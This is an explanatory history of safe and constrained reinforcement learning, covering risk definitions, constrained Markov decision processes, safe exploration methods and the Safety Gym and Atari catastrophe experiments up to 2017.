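# Why unsafe trial-and-error learning led to constrained reinforcement learning, and how its benchmarks define a safe episode

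## Learning by trial and error, and what a safety constraint adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well, without being shown the right action. Researchers have used the method to play Go and video games and to control robots. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, which measures harm, and a limit on how much harm the agent may accumulate.

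*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that the AI company OpenAI released in 2019. In one such task, a small robot moves across a flat floor on two driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. A green circle marks the goal, and each time the robot reaches it, a new goal appears somewhere else. Other circles mark danger zones, but nothing physically stops the robot from driving through them.

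### States, rewards and policies

The *state* is a complete description of the situation: where the robot is, which way it points, how fast it moves, and where the goal and danger zones are. A real robot's sensors usually give it only a partial view of the state. An *action* is what the agent does next, which in this case is how hard it drives each wheel. At each time step, the agent picks an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, perhaps a little for moving closer to the goal and more for arriving.

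The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may include some randomness. One run from a starting state to the end or the time limit is an *episode*. Suppose that the robot's episodes last 1,000 steps. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t$$

where τ stands for everything that happened in the episode and r_t for the reward at step t. There is also a discounted version, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, with γ a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course on the subject, gives two reasons for this: people tend to value sooner over later, and a sum over endless steps may not otherwise come to a finite number. Where every trial ends, the second reason falls away,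 and as Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes, γ can then simply be one.

Discounting is mostly a technical choice for rewards, but it matters more for harm. Driving through a danger zone at step 500 is as harmful as doing so at step 5, yet a discount factor of 0.99 would almost remove the later harm from the total.

A policy's return varies between episodes because the starting layout varies, the wheels may slip and the policy may be random. The standard aim is therefore to find the policy with the highest *expected* return, the average over all the episodes it could produce. This set-up is called a *Markov decision process*, and it consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, the distribution of starting states and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot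 reached that state.

### Why the agent has to try things

An agent that only repeats what has worked so far will never find anything better, so it must also try actions whose results it cannot yet estimate. This is called *exploration*. A simple scheme called epsilon-greedy picks a random action with some small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. With ε at 0.1, the robot would make about 100 random moves in an episode of 1,000 steps. These moves do no damage on an empty floor. But García and Fernández (2014) write in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that when the task is to keep a helicopter hovering, such a scheme may crash it repeatedly.

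How much an agent must find out by acting depends partly on whether it has a *model*, meaning a function that predicts the next state and the reward. A *model-based* agent can use its model to compare several courses of action and carry out only the best. A *model-free* agent adjusts its policy, or its estimates of how well each action turns out, directly from experience. OpenAI's *Part 2*, the next chapter of the same course, describes model-free methods as easier to build and tune, and model-based ones as able to learn from much less experience when they work. But a learned model contains errors, so an agent may end up with a policy that does well in the model and terribly in the real environment. The two approaches can also be combined. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes an architecture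 called Dyna, in which a learned model generates simulated experience to supplement real experience.

A model-free robot with no prior knowledge has to enter a danger zone before it can learn to avoid one, even if entering produces a bad signal. The robot learns from records, each of which holds a state, an action, the signal that followed and the next state. Until it has entered a danger zone, no record contains the bad signal, so no update can use that signal to make entering less likely. After one visit, a neural network can generalise, and the robot may learn to keep out of other zones that look similar, but only because it has already tried that action or a similar one. García and Fernández make the same point about random exploration in general, which has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable.

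*A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (2024) calls the problem more severe for model-free agents, for this reason. That seems right, although a model that starts blank and learns only from the robot's own driving also has no data on danger zones until the robot drives into one. Once the model has learned what the zones do and how the wheels respond, the agent can predict that a path ends in a zone and reject it without driving it. Avoiding the first visit takes prior knowledge, such as a map of the zones from a designer or demonstrations from a teacher. The paper supplies this knowledge through a pre-training phase, which produces a detector of unsafe situations. In the main environment, the agent explores freely until the detector fires, and then follows a safe policy.

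### Two ways to be unsafe

Suppose that someone watches the robot drive through a danger zone. There are two quite different explanations, and they call for different repairs.

The robot may enter danger zones because it is early in training and can barely steer. It may also enter them after it has learned very well. If the shortest route to the goal crosses a danger zone and the reward covers only progress towards the goal, the best policy is to drive straight through every time. More training will not fix this second problem, because it will only make the robot drive through the zone more efficiently.

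*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to distinguish harm caused by exploration from harm caused by a flawed reward function. The robot has to try different ways of mopping, and in doing so it might push the wet mop into a power socket. It might also knock over a vase because the direct path is faster and its reward function doesn't account for the vase. According to the paper, the second kind of harm arises "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

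Training in a simulator avoids most of the first problem, since a simulated robot can hit things without hurting anyone. Ray and colleagues accepted this in 2019, but expected training to move into the real world because people and other complex systems are hard to simulate. Some robots have not needed real-world training. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a real humanoid and a real drone with no further training. Simple physical measures can help too. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when training starts, and notes that a barrier or an automatic shutdown would keep people out of its reach. Such measures get harder to devise as the range of situations grows.

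None of this solves the second problem. If the reward leaves out the danger zones, the finished policy will have the same fault on the real floor as it had in the simulator.

Researchers call the first problem *safe exploration*, and some define it very strictly. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every intermediate policy to be safe, whereas general safe reinforcement learning requires this only of the final policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) likewise allows poor performance during learning but requires safety in every episode. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that agents often begin without prior knowledge and must explore to learn what safe behaviour is. For such agents the strict definition is almost contradictory, because they have to make a mistake to learn that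 it is one. So either the agent gets some knowledge in advance, or the people who train it accept some harm.

### Cost and its limit

The obvious repair for the second problem is to put the danger zones into the agent's instructions. One way is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Constrained reinforcement learning instead keeps harm in a signal of its own, the *cost*. In the simplest version, the cost c_t is 1 at any step where the robot is in a danger zone and 0 at every other step. The *episode cost* is the plain, undiscounted sum of these over the episode, so a robot that spends ten steps in danger zones has an episode cost of 10. (Control engineers often use "cost" for anything they want to minimise, such as energy use. Here it means only the harm signal.)

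A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, is a Markov decision process with one or more such costs and a limit for each. With a single cost, the problem that Ray and colleagues set their algorithms is:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, 𝔼 is the average over the episodes the policy produces, and d is the *cost limit*, a number that a person chooses. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected episode cost is at most d. Policies that meet the limit are *feasible*.

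Suppose the cost limit d is 10. A robot that never moves has a cost of zero if it starts outside the zones, so it is feasible but useless. A robot that takes the straight line might earn the highest return of all, but its expected cost of 60 exceeds the limit. A robot that goes around the zones but clips their edges for eight steps per episode is feasible, and it is the solution if no other feasible policy earns more. Feasible policies are compared only by reward, so reducing the expected cost further below 10 does not make a policy better under this formula.

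*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same undiscounted sums over a fixed number of steps, while Bloor and colleagues write the CMDP with discounted sums over an infinite horizon. Both put the limit on an expected value. This part of the definition matters most for what "safe" means, because a single episode can exceed the limit as long as the average over episodes stays within it.

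Policies that meet the same limit on expected cost can behave very differently. For example, one policy might spend exactly 10 steps in danger zones in every episode, while another avoids them in 19 episodes out of 20 and spends 200 steps in them in the twentieth. Both have an expected episode cost of 10, so both are feasible with d = 10, and if their returns are equal, the formula ranks them equally. But the second policy enters danger zones far less often, and its worst episode is much worse. Bloor and colleagues call this kind of guarantee statistical safety and point out that it does not prohibit individual violations.

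The limit constrains single episodes only weakly. Since costs are never negative, the chance that an episode's cost reaches k is at most d/k (Markov's inequality). With d = 10, at most one episode in ten can reach a cost of 100, but the limit doesn't restrict the chance that an episode enters a danger zone. A limit of 0.05 would hold that chance to 5%, and a limit of zero would make it zero. But a small d is a crude way to control the chance of a violation, because it also excludes policies like the second one above, which already keeps the chance at 5%. Mestres and colleagues accordingly treat a limit on the probability of a collision during an episode as not equivalent to a limit on expected cost, although they still describe the latter as a common approach in November 2026.

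The definition leaves two other problems open. First, it evaluates one policy at a time, while training produces many. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the CMDP does not by itself describe how to stay within the constraints during exploration, or how to evaluate whether an algorithm has done so. Second, the cost covers only the harms that someone thought to mark. Amodei and colleagues raised this problem for penalties in 2016, when they asked what happens if there are many different kinds of vase, and it also applies to a separate cost signal.

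Engineers usually mean something stricter by "safe" than a limit on an average. Bloor and colleagues write that applications in the chemical and process industries typically need constraints to hold at every time step, both during training and after deployment. Why, then, did researchers who were worried about crashes and injuries adopt a limit on an average? And what does a benchmark measure when it counts a policy as safe?

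## Safe reinforcement learning before deep learning, up to 2015

Researchers who worked on helicopters knew that trial-and-error learning was dangerous well before deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, reached reinforcement learning. In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) objected to E3, a leading exploration algorithm at the time. E3 is model-based and sends the agent towards states that its model predicts poorly, until the model is accurate for everything the agent can reach. It provably gets close to optimal performance in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states. On a helicopter, however, the poorly predicted states include ones that lead to a crash, and Abbeel and Ng expected that in a chemical plant they would include ones that lead to an explosion. They did not believe that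 E3 was practical for many robotics applications.

Their own first crash happened while a human pilot was exploring the aircraft's limits by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges. The strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air.

### Demonstrations and teachers

Abbeel and Ng's answer was to start from a demonstration:

1. A teacher performs the task, and the system records the states and actions.
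2. The agent fits a model to all the data so far and finds a policy that does well in that model.
3. The agent tries the policy on the real machine. If it does about as well as the teacher, the process stops. Otherwise the new data joins the old, and the agent goes back to step 2.

The agent never takes an action purely to explore. Abbeel and Ng still proved that, with high probability, the loop of updating the model and testing a new policy ends after a polynomial number of rounds, with a policy about as good as the teacher's or better. The teacher's data makes the model accurate for the teacher's own behaviour. If a new policy does at least as well as the teacher's in the model but clearly worse on the machine, the model must be wrong about something the new policy encountered. The failed test supplies data on that error, and the model can have only a limited number of such errors, so the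 number of failed tests is also limited.

The proof limits how many tests fail but not how badly they fail, so a failed test may still be a crash. Abbeel and Ng claimed only that policies which try to do well tend to be more benign. They reported that none of the dozens of policies they had used had jerked the helicopter about as their pilot did. This evidence from a real helicopter is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

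In work that first appeared in 2012, García and Fernández let the agent fall back on its teacher, a safe but mediocre controller, while it learned. Their algorithm first copies the controller by storing examples of what it did in each state. The algorithm then adds a little random noise to the actions to look for improvements. If the agent reaches a state too far from every stored one, the original controller takes over. They tested the algorithm in simulation on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and managing a company, where the agent had to avoid bankruptcy.

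García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, later pointed out a weakness in their own method. The controller takes over only after the agent has left familiar states, which may be too late. A 2013 version of the method replaced the sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar states with a risk that rises as the agent approaches unfamiliar ones.

### Worst cases and variance

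The danger with a helicopter is fairly obvious. Researchers who wanted a general method first had to define risk, and they disagreed on how to do so.

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be "treacherous" as a basis for decisions, and noted that most researchers in the field had not yet addressed risk. In one of Heger's examples, which the 2015 survey reproduces, an agent can choose between a steady policy and a gamble. The steady policy always returns 310 + 2γ, where γ is the discount factor. The gamble returns 311 + 2γ on average but can return as little as 44 + 2γ. An agent that maximises expected return will choose the gamble, risking a return 266 lower for an average gain of 1.

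Heger proposed choosing the policy with the best worst case instead, and gave a model-free algorithm for finding it. The agent keeps an estimate Q̂(s, a) of the worst return that can follow action a in state s. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it updates the estimate:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left(\hat{Q}(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\right)$$

The estimate can only fall. A single unlucky outcome lowers it for good, no matter how rare that outcome is.

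Judging a policy by its worst case is a serious problem wherever chance plays a part. If the wheels of the small robot from Safety Gym could slip in any direction at any moment, some sequence of slips would lead into a danger zone from almost any route, so a wide detour would have the same worst case as a narrow miss. In 2003, Gaskett tried Heger's algorithm in a simulated world with a cliff and found that such extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, by Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), likewise calls the worst-case criterion typically too restrictive. Heger had also suggested a milder version that ignores outcomes rarer than a chosen probability, an approach related to the tail-cost measures in later work.

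Other researchers treated risk as variability. The simplest version subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return, an idea from Markowitz's work on investment portfolios in 1952. Another version maximises an exponential function of the return, which comes to nearly the same thing when the parameter β is small:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

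A negative β penalises variance. Mihatsch and Neuneier saw no obvious way to turn this second version into a model-free algorithm, although Borkar derived one for small problems at about the same time.

Variance counts unexpectedly good outcomes as just as risky as unexpectedly bad ones, and it can understate disasters that are severe but very rare. A more basic fault is that it may be zero for a policy that wrecks the machine every time.

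### The probability of an accident

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, stopped looking at the return and looked at the machine. Some states are simply errors, such as a pressure at which a chemical plant may explode. They defined the risk of a policy π from a starting state x as the probability that it ever reaches an error state:

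$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = P\left(\text{some } x_i \in \Phi \mid x_0 = x\right)$$

where Φ is the set of error states and x_i is the state at step i.

They showed the difference in a six-by-six grid. The squares along two edges are errors, two other squares are goals, and each move goes in a wrong direction with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and reaching an error gives no reward and ends the episode. Every policy has the same worst case, and a policy that heads for the errors as fast as possible has no more variance than one that heads for the goals as fast as possible. So neither measure gives a safety reason to prefer the policy that heads for the goals.

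Geibel and Wysotzki then expressed their risk as a cost by giving the agent a second signal, which is 1 if the episode ends in an error and 0 otherwise. The undiscounted sum of this signal over an episode is either 0 or 1, so its average is the probability of an error. They sought the highest expected return among policies whose risk stays within a threshold ω. This formulation, which came 14 years before Safety Gym, is a constrained Markov decision process with a separate, undiscounted cost. Unlike in Safety Gym, the first error ends the episode, so limiting the average cost also limits the chance of an accident.

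They had considered giving errors a large negative reward and gave two reasons against it. A designer who sets such a penalty still doesn't know how likely errors are under the resulting policy. And if the return represents a chemical plant's yield, they thought it inappropriate for the same number to reflect an explosion that could kill people.

Their algorithm is model-free. It learns separate estimates of return and risk and ranks actions by ξ × return − risk. It starts with ξ = 0, which gives roughly the safest policy and shows whether any policy can meet the risk threshold, ω. It then raises ξ in steps until the risk in some state exceeds ω. In the grid, with ω = 0.13, the policy with the highest return had an average value of 0.46 but exceeded the threshold in two squares. The safest policy had a value of 0.442. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, with a policy between these two.

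If return and risk use the same discount factor, a weight of 0.64 is equivalent to a penalty of about 1.56 for each error. So the algorithm searches for the penalty that a person would otherwise have to guess, much as later Lagrangian methods do. Geibel and Wysotzki had no general proof that it converges, but it worked on a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column, where the liquid's level and composition had to stay within bounds throughout the run with a given probability.

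### Points of no return

By the time an agent reaches an error state, it may be too late to avoid harm. In 2008, *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues at the engineering company Siemens, defined safety by what the agent can still avoid. They had industrial plants in mind. A transition is *fatal* if its reward falls below a threshold. A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting there can guarantee that the agent avoids a fatal transition. It is *critical* if such a policy exists but at least one action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are *safe*.

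Their simplified simulation of a gas turbine shows why these grades matter. The fuel level ranges from 0 to 1, and the agent can change it by 0.05 per step. More fuel means more power, but it also drives a "humming" in the combustion chamber that can damage the turbine. At each step the humming is multiplied by twice the new fuel level, so it grows whenever fuel is above 0.5.

Suppose the turbine starts with fuel at 0.5 and humming at 0.1, and the agent raises the fuel eight times in a row. By their equations, fuel is now at 0.9, humming at about 1.8 and the reward at 3.1, compared with the optimal policy's average of 1.166. But the agent can no longer save the turbine. Even if it cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the humming passes 10 on the fourth step and the reward falls to about −2, below the fatal threshold of −1.

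To avoid such states, Hans and colleagues used a backup policy that returns the plant to a safe region, and a learned estimate of the lowest reward to expect if the agent takes an action and then switches to the backup. In two simulated experiments, the agent explored much of the state space without a fatal transition, and the resulting policies averaged between 1.132 and 1.166. The method requires a safe controller, or a teacher whose data can produce one, and it had not yet been tested on a real plant.

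Under these definitions, any positive probability of a fatal transition makes an action fatal. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) considered certainty too strict a requirement for most environments and let the user choose a probability δ. They also defined safety as the ability to go back, giving the example of skiers who avoid valleys without a lift. The proofs for most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't return to flight after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if an agent recalled at an arbitrary moment can get home with probability at least δ.

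They gave counterexamples to simpler definitions of safety. A list of safe states is not enough, because the same state can be acceptable for an agent that passes through and fatal for one that keeps taking chances there. Requiring that a way home exists is not enough either. If two maps are equally likely and the way home leads through a different place on each, the agent can be certain that a route exists without knowing which one to take.

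Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently on large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore solved a stricter problem that a computer can solve efficiently. They tested the method in simulation on terrain data for a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. An ordinary exploration algorithm soon got its rover stuck in a crater. They scored each run by how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed. The ordinary algorithm scored 3,214, while safe exploration scored 7,680 with δ at 0.98 and 35,975 with δ at 0.70.

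The safety constraint improved exploration because a rover stuck in a crater can't explore much more. The highest-scoring setting still allowed a 30% chance of never getting home, which would be hard to justify for a real rover. In 2019, Ray and colleagues rejected reversibility as a general definition of safety.

### Constraints from operations research

Moldovan and Abbeel computed their exploration policy by solving a CMDP, citing Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for the method. The framework comes from operations research, the mathematics of running systems such as warehouses and networks, and was not originally about preventing crashes or injuries. Several researchers showed in 1960 that linear programming could solve ordinary Markov decision processes, and Derman's 1970 book on the subject included a chapter on adding constraints. A typical constrained problem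 is to run an inventory at the lowest total cost while keeping shortages below a given level.

Altman worked on communication networks, where a controller may need to maximise throughput while limiting delays and lost data. His *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* gives the example of choosing another route for a call or message when the direct one is unavailable.

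Limiting an average makes sense in such problems, because an empty shelf or a late message is a nuisance and what matters is how often it happens over a long time. Researchers who worried about crashes seem to have ended up with a limit on an average partly because they adopted a framework whose theory was ready, from a field where single failures did not matter much.

The theory really was ready, at least for small problems with known transition probabilities. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The problem is then:

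$$\max_{x \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a} x(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \ \text{ for every } s'$$

$$\text{and}\quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d$$

r is the reward, c is the cost, p₀ gives the probability of starting in each state and P gives the transition probabilities. The second line requires the visits to a state to equal the visits that begin there plus the discounted visits that arrive through transitions. The third line limits the discounted cost. Every line only adds up unknowns multiplied by known numbers, so this is a linear program, and standard software can solve it. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, a′) over all actions a′.

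That policy may have to choose between actions at random. The robot's straight line to the goal has an expected cost of 60, and the limit is 10. Suppose the only other route avoids the danger zones altogether but earns less. The optimal policy is then to drive straight through with probability 1/6 and go round otherwise, which has an expected cost of exactly 10. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that with one constraint, an optimal policy needs at most one action more than a policy without randomness, so the robot has to choose at random in one state at most. Choosing this way would be fine for managing stock, but it is odd for driving, because the robot deliberately goes through the danger zones in an average of one episode out of six.

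Linear programming does not scale to most robots because it requires an unknown for every pair of state and action. On the Martian grid, which had 5,000 squares, Moldovan and Abbeel needed about six seconds to plan a single step at δ = 0.98. If ten measurements describe a robot's state, and a designer divides each into only ten levels, there are ten billion states. Linear programming also requires known transition probabilities. Geibel and Wysotzki named the need for a known model and the difficulty of handling continuous states as limits of the existing methods for CMDPs, and their learning algorithm avoided both.

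### The field in 2015

García and Fernández's survey divides safe reinforcement learning into two branches. Methods in the first change what the agent aims for. Those in the second leave the aim alone and change how the agent explores. Their comparison of individual methods has 30 entries:

| Branch | Approach | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Change the aim | Worst case | 2 |
| Change the aim | Trade-off between return and risk | 4 |
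| Change the aim | Constraints | 4 |
| Change the exploration | Initial knowledge | 5 |
| Change the exploration | Policy derived from demonstrations | 2 |
| Change the exploration | Advice from a teacher | 11 |
| Change the exploration | Exploration guided by a risk measure | 2 |

Constraints were thus one option among many, and methods that used a teacher were far more common. The four constrained entries also differ from Safety Gym, because none of them limits a count of unsafe events. One keeps the expected return above a minimum, one keeps its variance below a maximum, and one is Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return to where it started. The last is a system for collecting tax debts, with legal and business rules as constraints, which Abe and colleagues deployed at New York State's tax department and described in 2010. Geibel and Wysotzki came closest to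 limiting a count of unsafe events, but the survey lists their work under trade-offs because their algorithm weighs risk against return.

García and Fernández thought constraints seemed a natural solution but raised three objections. First, a threshold that is neither too permissive nor too restrictive is hard to choose. Second, constraints do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. Third, they tie risk to the return or its variance, which is wrong for most risky tasks. The third objection applies to two of the four entries, but not to a limit on a separate cost. The first two apply equally to Safety Gym, because a person still has to choose the limit d, and an agent that learns from scratch still has accidents before it meets that limit.

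They added that an agent which learns Geibel and Wysotzki's risk from experience has to visit error states repeatedly. For example, if a policy crashes in 1% of episodes, estimating that rate with a standard error of a fifth of its value takes about 2,500 episodes, including about 25 crashes. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but in real flights it would destroy about 25 helicopters.

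Research on safe reinforcement learning began before deep learning, so the common account that it arose from deep learning's failures is wrong about its origins. Heger had described the problem by 1994, and by 2005 there was a model-free algorithm with a separate cost and a threshold. Of the survey's 30 entries, 21 are model-free. Some researchers in this period used neural networks, including Geibel and Wysotzki for their tank and Hans and colleagues for their turbine.

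García and Fernández found few methods that could handle continuous states and continuous actions together, which most robots require. Most of the methods that changed the agent's objective were designed to produce a safe policy by the end of training, not to prevent accidents during it. There was also no common test, and García and Fernández thought one would be difficult to create because researchers defined risk so differently that their methods led to different "safe" policies.

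## Unsafe training in deep reinforcement learning, 2013 to 2017

Success in video games drew most researchers to deep reinforcement learning. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented an agent that learned seven Atari games from the screen image, with no prior knowledge of any game and the same network design and settings for all seven. It beat all earlier learning methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

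The algorithm, called a deep Q-network or DQN, is model-free. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the discounted return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent stores a record of each step, including the reward r and the next state s′, in a memory. The algorithm keeps drawing random records from this memory and moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

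$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Several features of this design make sense only if nothing the agent does can cause lasting harm. At the start, every action was random. The share of random actions fell to one in ten over the first million frames and stayed there for the other nine million. The memory held only the latest million frames, so older mistakes dropped out. During training, the algorithm turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1, so that the same settings would suit games with very different scores. A penalty of 1,000 for wrecking a machine would therefore have counted the same as losing a single point.

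Trial-and-error learning was reasonable for Atari games, because losing a game does no harm when the computer can start another. By 2015 similar methods had taught simulated robots to walk and run, where a fall only meant a reset. Abbeel and Ng's helicopter had started from a human demonstration, and Hans and colleagues had relied on a safe backup controller for their turbine. The new agents had neither a demonstration nor a backup controller, and they needed millions of steps to learn.

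### The argument against careless exploration

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues explained why trial-and-error learning could be dangerous for real machines. In an Atari game, the worst result is a lower score or some damage to a character, but a robot can destroy itself or get into a state that it cannot leave. They wrote that two common exploration methods "make no attempt to avoid these dangerous situations". Epsilon-greedy, which DQN used, picks some actions at random. R-max, a model-based algorithm, treats every untried action as if it were excellent, which leads it to try them.

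The argument resembles the one Abbeel and Ng made against E3 in 2005, but Amodei and colleagues added that some newer methods explore by committing to one policy for a long stretch instead of making isolated random moves. This finds rewards faster but could also do more harm. A robot just west of a cliff may mostly shuffle about if it moves at random, but it will walk off the edge if it has committed to exploring eastwards.

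Amodei and colleagues thought that a little prior knowledge should often be enough to tell safe exploration from dangerous exploration. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. Engineers often wrote such knowledge in by hand, for example with a rule that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid. They also didn't expect human supervision to solve this problem easily, since an agent may explore too often or too fast for people to check.

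"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reported no experiments on exploration. It proposed a set of toy environments in which an unwary agent would come to harm but a clever one could predict the danger.

### Invented catastrophes in three games

The fullest experiment came a year later. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, asked whether an agent could learn a task without a single catastrophe, by which they meant an action that a human overseer would find unacceptable even at the start of training. Atari games have no such actions, so they declared certain outcomes catastrophic:

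| Game | Algorithm | Catastrophe | Does the game's own reward favour avoiding it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A3C | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No |
| Space Invaders | Double DQN | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Yes |
| Road Runner | A3C | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Yes |

Double DQN is a variant of DQN. A3C, also model-free, adjusts a policy directly and keeps no memory of old experience.

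Without human oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games, but the causes differed. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving to the bottom of the screen. The game doesn't penalize this, so the agent had no reason to avoid it. The objective omitted the harm, as it did with the vase in the cleaning robot's path. In Space Invaders and Road Runner, avoiding catastrophes eventually increases the agent's reward, but according to Saunders and colleagues, the agents never played well enough to learn this. The counts from these two games are better evidence of the danger of trial-and-error learning, although they also reflect how poorly the agents had learned by the end.

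An earlier, smaller experiment isolates the harm done during learning more cleanly. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) used Catcher, a simplified relative of Pong, and added a large penalty whenever the paddle broke a speed limit. One agent learned from the penalty alone. For another, a short program blocked every action that would have broken the limit. After 400,000 actions the two performed about equally well on average, so the unprotected agent had largely learned to keep to the limit. But its total return over training was about five times worse, a factor that depends on how large a penalty the researchers chose. This is the pattern one would expect if unsafe exploration did most of its damage early in training.

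Researchers invented all these hazards. Nobody was hurt and no machine broke, and choosing a different forbidden zone would have changed the count. The experiments can show how an algorithm responds to a given kind of hazard, but not how often a real robot would have an accident.

### Penalties and forgetting

Saunders and colleagues also tried to correct rewards that left out harm by adding a penalty for it. A person first blocked all of an agent's catastrophes. After that, the agent was free to cause them but received a large penalty each time. The penalty exceeded the agents' best score by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so an agent could never gain enough from a catastrophe to offset the penalty. In Space Invaders, Double DQN clipped all rewards to 1 or −1, which made such a large penalty impossible and the test much weaker.

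The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the three games.

Why would an agent go back to something so costly after it has learned to avoid it? Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had proposed an answer, which is that the network forgets. In Heger's algorithm of 1994, every state and action had its own entry in a table, and one bad outcome lowered that entry for good. A neural network has no separate entries. Every update changes weights that the network uses for many states at once, so its estimate for a state can drift even when the agent never goes there. For a DQN agent, the cycle runs as follows:

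1. The agent has many accidents early on, and the memory fills with records of them.
2. It learns to avoid accidents, and safe experience gradually pushes the old records out.
3. The algorithm now trains the network on safe states alone, so nothing holds down its estimates for the dangerous ones.
4. The estimates drift upwards, the agent returns to the danger and has another accident.

A larger memory only delays this. If an agent has 1,000 accidents in its first 100,000 steps and none afterwards, accidents make up 1% of its records after 100,000 steps but only 0.01% after 10 million.

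Lipton and colleagues built a game called Adventure Seeker to show the effect. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 to the left or right each turn, plus some random noise. The reward equals the position, so it increases as the player climbs to the right. A player who goes past either end falls off and the episode ends. The best policy is to go right below a certain point and left above it. DQN quickly found a good policy, but with further training it deteriorated into always moving right, which leads from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 turns. On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, DQN eventually kept failing at a constant rate.

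Their remedy was a second network, the fear model F, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. It learns from two stores, one of states that came shortly before a catastrophe and one of safe states, and each training batch takes half its examples from each. The store of dangerous states is never emptied, which is feasible because catastrophes are rare. The algorithm then subtracts the fear from DQN's usual target y:

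$$y_{\text{fear}} = y - \lambda F(s')$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a fear radius of 5 steps and λ at 40, every such agent on Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 episodes. Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20. With a short radius some runs did badly, because the fear model raised the alarm only in the last five moves, when the pole was already past saving. Hans and colleagues had found the same with their gas turbine, where the time to act came well before the damage.

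The penalty can also distort the task. Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, then adding an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. This bound is useful when λ is small, but at λ = 40 it is useless once ε reaches 2.5%, because the possible loss then equals the highest possible reward.

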